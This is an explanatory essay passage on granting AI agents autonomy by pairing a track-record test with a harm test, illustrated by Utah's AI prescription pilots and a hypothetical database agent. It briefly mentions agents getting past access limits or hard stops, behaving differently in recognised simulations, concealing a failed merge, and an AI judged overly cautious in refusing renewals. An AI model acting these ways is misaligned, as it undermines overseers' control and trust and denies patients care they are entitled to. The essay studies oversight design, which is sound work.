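It makes sense to raise both the required score and the number of scenarios. An agent that fails three of 300 scenarios scores 99%, but its true error rate could reasonably be as high as 2.6%. If it fails three of 3,000, it scores 99.9% and the upper bound falls to about 0.26%.

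An agent could pass every test scenario even if the scenarios left out more than half of the rules it has to follow. Tuan and Sanyal compared several ways of generating scenarios, using 125 regulatory requirements from finance, insurance and healthcare. Their own method, which starts from a structured description of an industry's rules, covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for a common method that starts from imaginary users. Their method's advantage over simply prompting a model for scenarios was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

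Anthropic takes a less numerical approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants its models to have. It expects to give AI systems more autonomy as its trust in their values and behaviour improves. Values and behaviour are closer to propensity than to either kind of capability. Anthropic treats granting irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. Whether power can be revoked also matters for the harm test, because a company can correct a mistaken permission much more easily if it can withdraw it.

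### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has a staged scheme that lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, a decision that normally requires a doctor or another licensed prescriber. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it refers complicated cases to a doctor.

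The original agreement had three phases.

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

These phases work like a reliability test. Other terms limit the harm the AI could do, regardless of its record. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it begins with what could go wrong, and that it is less willing to allow a trial when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

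Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (January 2026) cited a Politico report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed agreement counted the first 250 patients overall. The office has since changed the rule. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

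### How much 250 prescriptions can show

If 250 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the serious error rate at 1.2%. A clean first batch is therefore reasonably compatible with 12 serious errors in the next 1,000 prescriptions.

Counting prescriptions by drug class makes a large difference to the bound. The original list sorts its drugs into nine classes. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly across them, each class would have about 28, which gives a bound of about 10% per class. With 250 in each class, the bound is 1.2% for every class.

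Even one class can include drugs with very different risks. The original cardiovascular class included common drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure as well as flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. A clean batch consisting mostly of cholesterol drugs would provide little evidence about flecainide. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines.

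The 1.2% figure also assumes that physicians find no failures, but in practice they disagreed with some of the AI's recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When they asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case. If approval by either physician counts as agreement, the figure rises to 97%.

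If these percentages came from 250 recommendations, 91% agreement would mean about 23 disagreements, and the true disagreement rate could reasonably be as high as 13%. At 97% agreement, there would be about eight disagreements, and the true rate could reasonably be as high as almost 6%.

But a disagreement isn't necessarily a serious error. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in every reported disagreement as at most minor to moderate. If a full batch contained no serious errors, the 1.2% bound would apply to the serious error rate. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, so 91% may be close to the best score a careful prescriber could get.

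Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, which is a good reason for the independent evaluation the state has begun. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the signed agreement required a review of every decision. For 1,000 patients, checking 10% means 100 reviews and a bound of 3%, while checking every decision means 1,000 reviews and a bound of 0.3%.

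Utah has approved a smaller first batch for an AI system that starts new treatments. Nolla Health's system has prescribed acne medicines since October 2026, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 afterwards, in weekly batches. They then review at least 10% each month. Finding no errors in the first 100 cases would support an upper bound of only 3% on the error rate. But the system may prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, and must not treat minors, pregnant patients or people with severe acne. A company can reasonably accept a weaker record when the worst likely outcome is less serious.

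For pilots like Nolla's, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires at least 95% agreement with physicians before prescriptions can be issued first and reviewed later. Doctronic doesn't have to meet this threshold, but its results would fail under one counting method (91%) and pass under another (97%).

### Four decisions about the database

The company can now apply both tests to each kind of work its agent does. Suppose 280 of the 300 reviewed changes were postcode corrections, and the agent has since completed 3,000 merges in shadow running without a serious error.

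| Track record | Potential for harm | Work | Permission | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Correcting postcodes | The agent works alone | It can edit only address fields, and the administrator checks a random sample each week |
| Weak | Low | Labelling customers by region, which it has never done | The agent acts first, and the administrator reviews every label the same day | It can write only to the label field, and one command reverses a day's work |
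| Strong | High | Merging customer records | The agent merges alone | It has no access to the backups, makes at most 20 merges a day, and keeps both original records for a year |
| Weak | High | Upgrading the whole database | The agent practises on a copy, and the administrator does the real upgrade | It has no password for the live upgrade system |

The 280 postcodes support a bound of about 1.1% on the error rate. That is low enough if an error might delay a parcel, but not if it could mix up two customers' accounts. "Strong" therefore means strong enough given the harm an ordinary mistake would cause.

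The merging decision changes the most. The head of operations gets the unreviewed merges he wanted, and the security officer gets the backups moved out of the agent's reach. Before the agent starts, the engineer should test on a copy of the system whether the agent can exceed the daily limit or reach the backups. If it can, the company has to repair the barrier first, however good the agent's merges are.

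The upgrade could move up the table if the agent completes several hundred upgrades on copies and recovers from the failures the engineer introduces. The company might then let the agent do the real upgrade, with the administrator watching and a tested way to restore the old version.

### Ending and reducing a permission

A permission should lapse when the track record no longer describes the system doing the work. Replacing the model is the clearest case, which is why Tuan and Sanyal tie their certificate to a specific version of an agent. Smaller changes can matter too. In Doctronic's early data, the AI didn't recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but the physicians' earlier reviews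 would then apply to a more cautious system than the one in use.

When an agent gets a new tool, its permission for any work that uses the tool should also end, and the company has to repeat the harm test even if the agent is as reliable as before.

A move into a new domain is harder to notice because the software may stay the same. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. The agent was running in shadow mode, so the bank did not act on its results. A database agent with a good record on British customers could make similar mistakes after its company buys a firm in Hanoi.

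Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, point to ISO 21448, a safety standard, as a way to deal with this. Engineers define the conditions in which a system should work, make sure it can detect when it has left them, and give it a safe fallback. The database agent could send any record with a foreign address to the administrator until it has a track record with such addresses.

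After any of these changes, the company can restore the permission once the agent has done well enough on a replay of old requests or on new ones under review.

Other events should reduce a permission without ending it. Suppose the company lets the agent merge alone because it believes the serious error rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and checks 20 random merges a week. If the belief is right, the chance of finding at least one serious error in four weeks is no more than about 8%, and of finding two or more, no more than about 0.3%. After one error, the administrator should read more of that month's merges, and after two she should go back to reviewing merges in advance. A single error can justify returning to advance review if it is severe enough. In Utah's care pathway pilots, such as Nolla's, a severe adverse event stops the automated process and returns every case to physician review.

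A company can also respond to evidence about harm by tightening the agent's limits without withdrawing its permission. If an evaluator finds that the same model can get past a common kind of access control, the company should replace that control, even if its own agent has never tried to get past it.

Finally, a permission should have an end date, so that the people who want to keep it have to argue for renewal, rather than someone else having to notice a problem and argue for withdrawal. Doctronic's first term ran for 12 months, and the office treats any continuation as a fresh decision. Utah can also end an agreement at any time and for any reason, which would be harsh for an employee but is sensible for software.

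### Objections to the rule

Running two tests may take more time than the autonomy is worth. In its early update on Doctronic, the Utah office had no robust evidence of benefits, and after seven months physicians were still reviewing every renewal. Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each of nine classes means 2,250 reviews. At five minutes each, they would take about 188 hours, or roughly five weeks of one physician's time, which seems modest for a service that could eventually cover a whole state. The delay is a bigger problem, because a class with two requests a week would need 125 weeks to complete its batch, well beyond the pilot's first term.

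A company can reduce this burden by testing on old cases and starting with tasks where mistakes do little harm. Even that may be too much for a small business whose agent drafts a few invoices a week, and the owner could sensibly keep approving each invoice.

Evaluators may also never settle the upper bound on harm. Limiting an agent's access means they only have to ask whether it can get past the limit, not everything it could do, but they can't prove that it can't get past. Independent testers found possible weaknesses in Doctronic's system that deliberate misuse could exploit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The likelihood of harm to typical users doesn't address the worry about deliberate misuse. The hard stops address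 part of it, provided that they work outside the AI and a clever message can't switch them off.

Some agents need dangerous access to do their jobs. An agent that manages backups must be able to delete old ones, so the company can't take that power away. It could instead delay every deletion by 30 days, during which a person can cancel it. If no such arrangement would keep the possible loss bearable, the rule requires a person to approve each deletion, however good the agent's record is. This may waste a lot of time if the agent is safe, but the company can't know whether it is.

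The most serious gap is that neither test directly measures propensity, or how the agent is inclined to behave. The reliability test captures some of it, since an agent that guesses when it should ask will make more mistakes, but most of the record comes from work under review or from simulations that the agent may recognise. The harm test deliberately ignores propensity. The company therefore needs other evidence, such as random checks of unreviewed work and trials with impossible requests. An agent that conceals a failed merge should lose its permission to merge alone even if the merge did no damage, because the company relies on honest reports to find the errors it doesn't check for.

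A company that pays its supplier for every request completed without human help gives the supplier a reason to make the agent ask for it less often. Utah's office says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases to a person.

### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face reject the search for a threshold that would justify full autonomy, which they define as a system's ability to write and run its own code beyond any constraints people have set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow with each bit of control people give up, and that developers should build agents that leave some control with people. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the mistake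 by comparing different warning systems.

The two-test rule would never permit full autonomy in this sense, because the harm test always leaves limits in place. Even at Tuan and Sanyal's highest level, the agent works within boundaries. So Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion doesn't rule out letting the database agent correct postcodes on its own, but their argument that risk rises with autonomy still applies.

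That argument also doesn't show that the risk outweighs the benefit at every level. Review has risks too, since reviewers get tired and patients can run out of medicine while they wait. Doctronic, in its proposal to Utah, cites a report that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. This is a reasonable argument for automatically renewing familiar drugs, but not for letting a system choose its own limits. Feng and colleagues mention the case against full autonomy among the concerns about agents, but respond by asking developers to choose a level of autonomy that suits each use.

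John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, takes a position between these views on medical AI. According to HealthDay, he told the Los Angeles Times that systems practising medicine on their own must meet very high standards, as people do, and that he doesn't think they can. Whyte's objection would no longer apply if a system met the standard, but Mitchell and colleagues' still would. Utah's office doesn't permanently rule out any clinical use, but asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

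For the worst harms, these positions may lead to the same decision. Someone who wanted to let an agent act without limits, but would accept at most a one in a million chance of an irreversible disaster each time, would need to see about three million trials without one.
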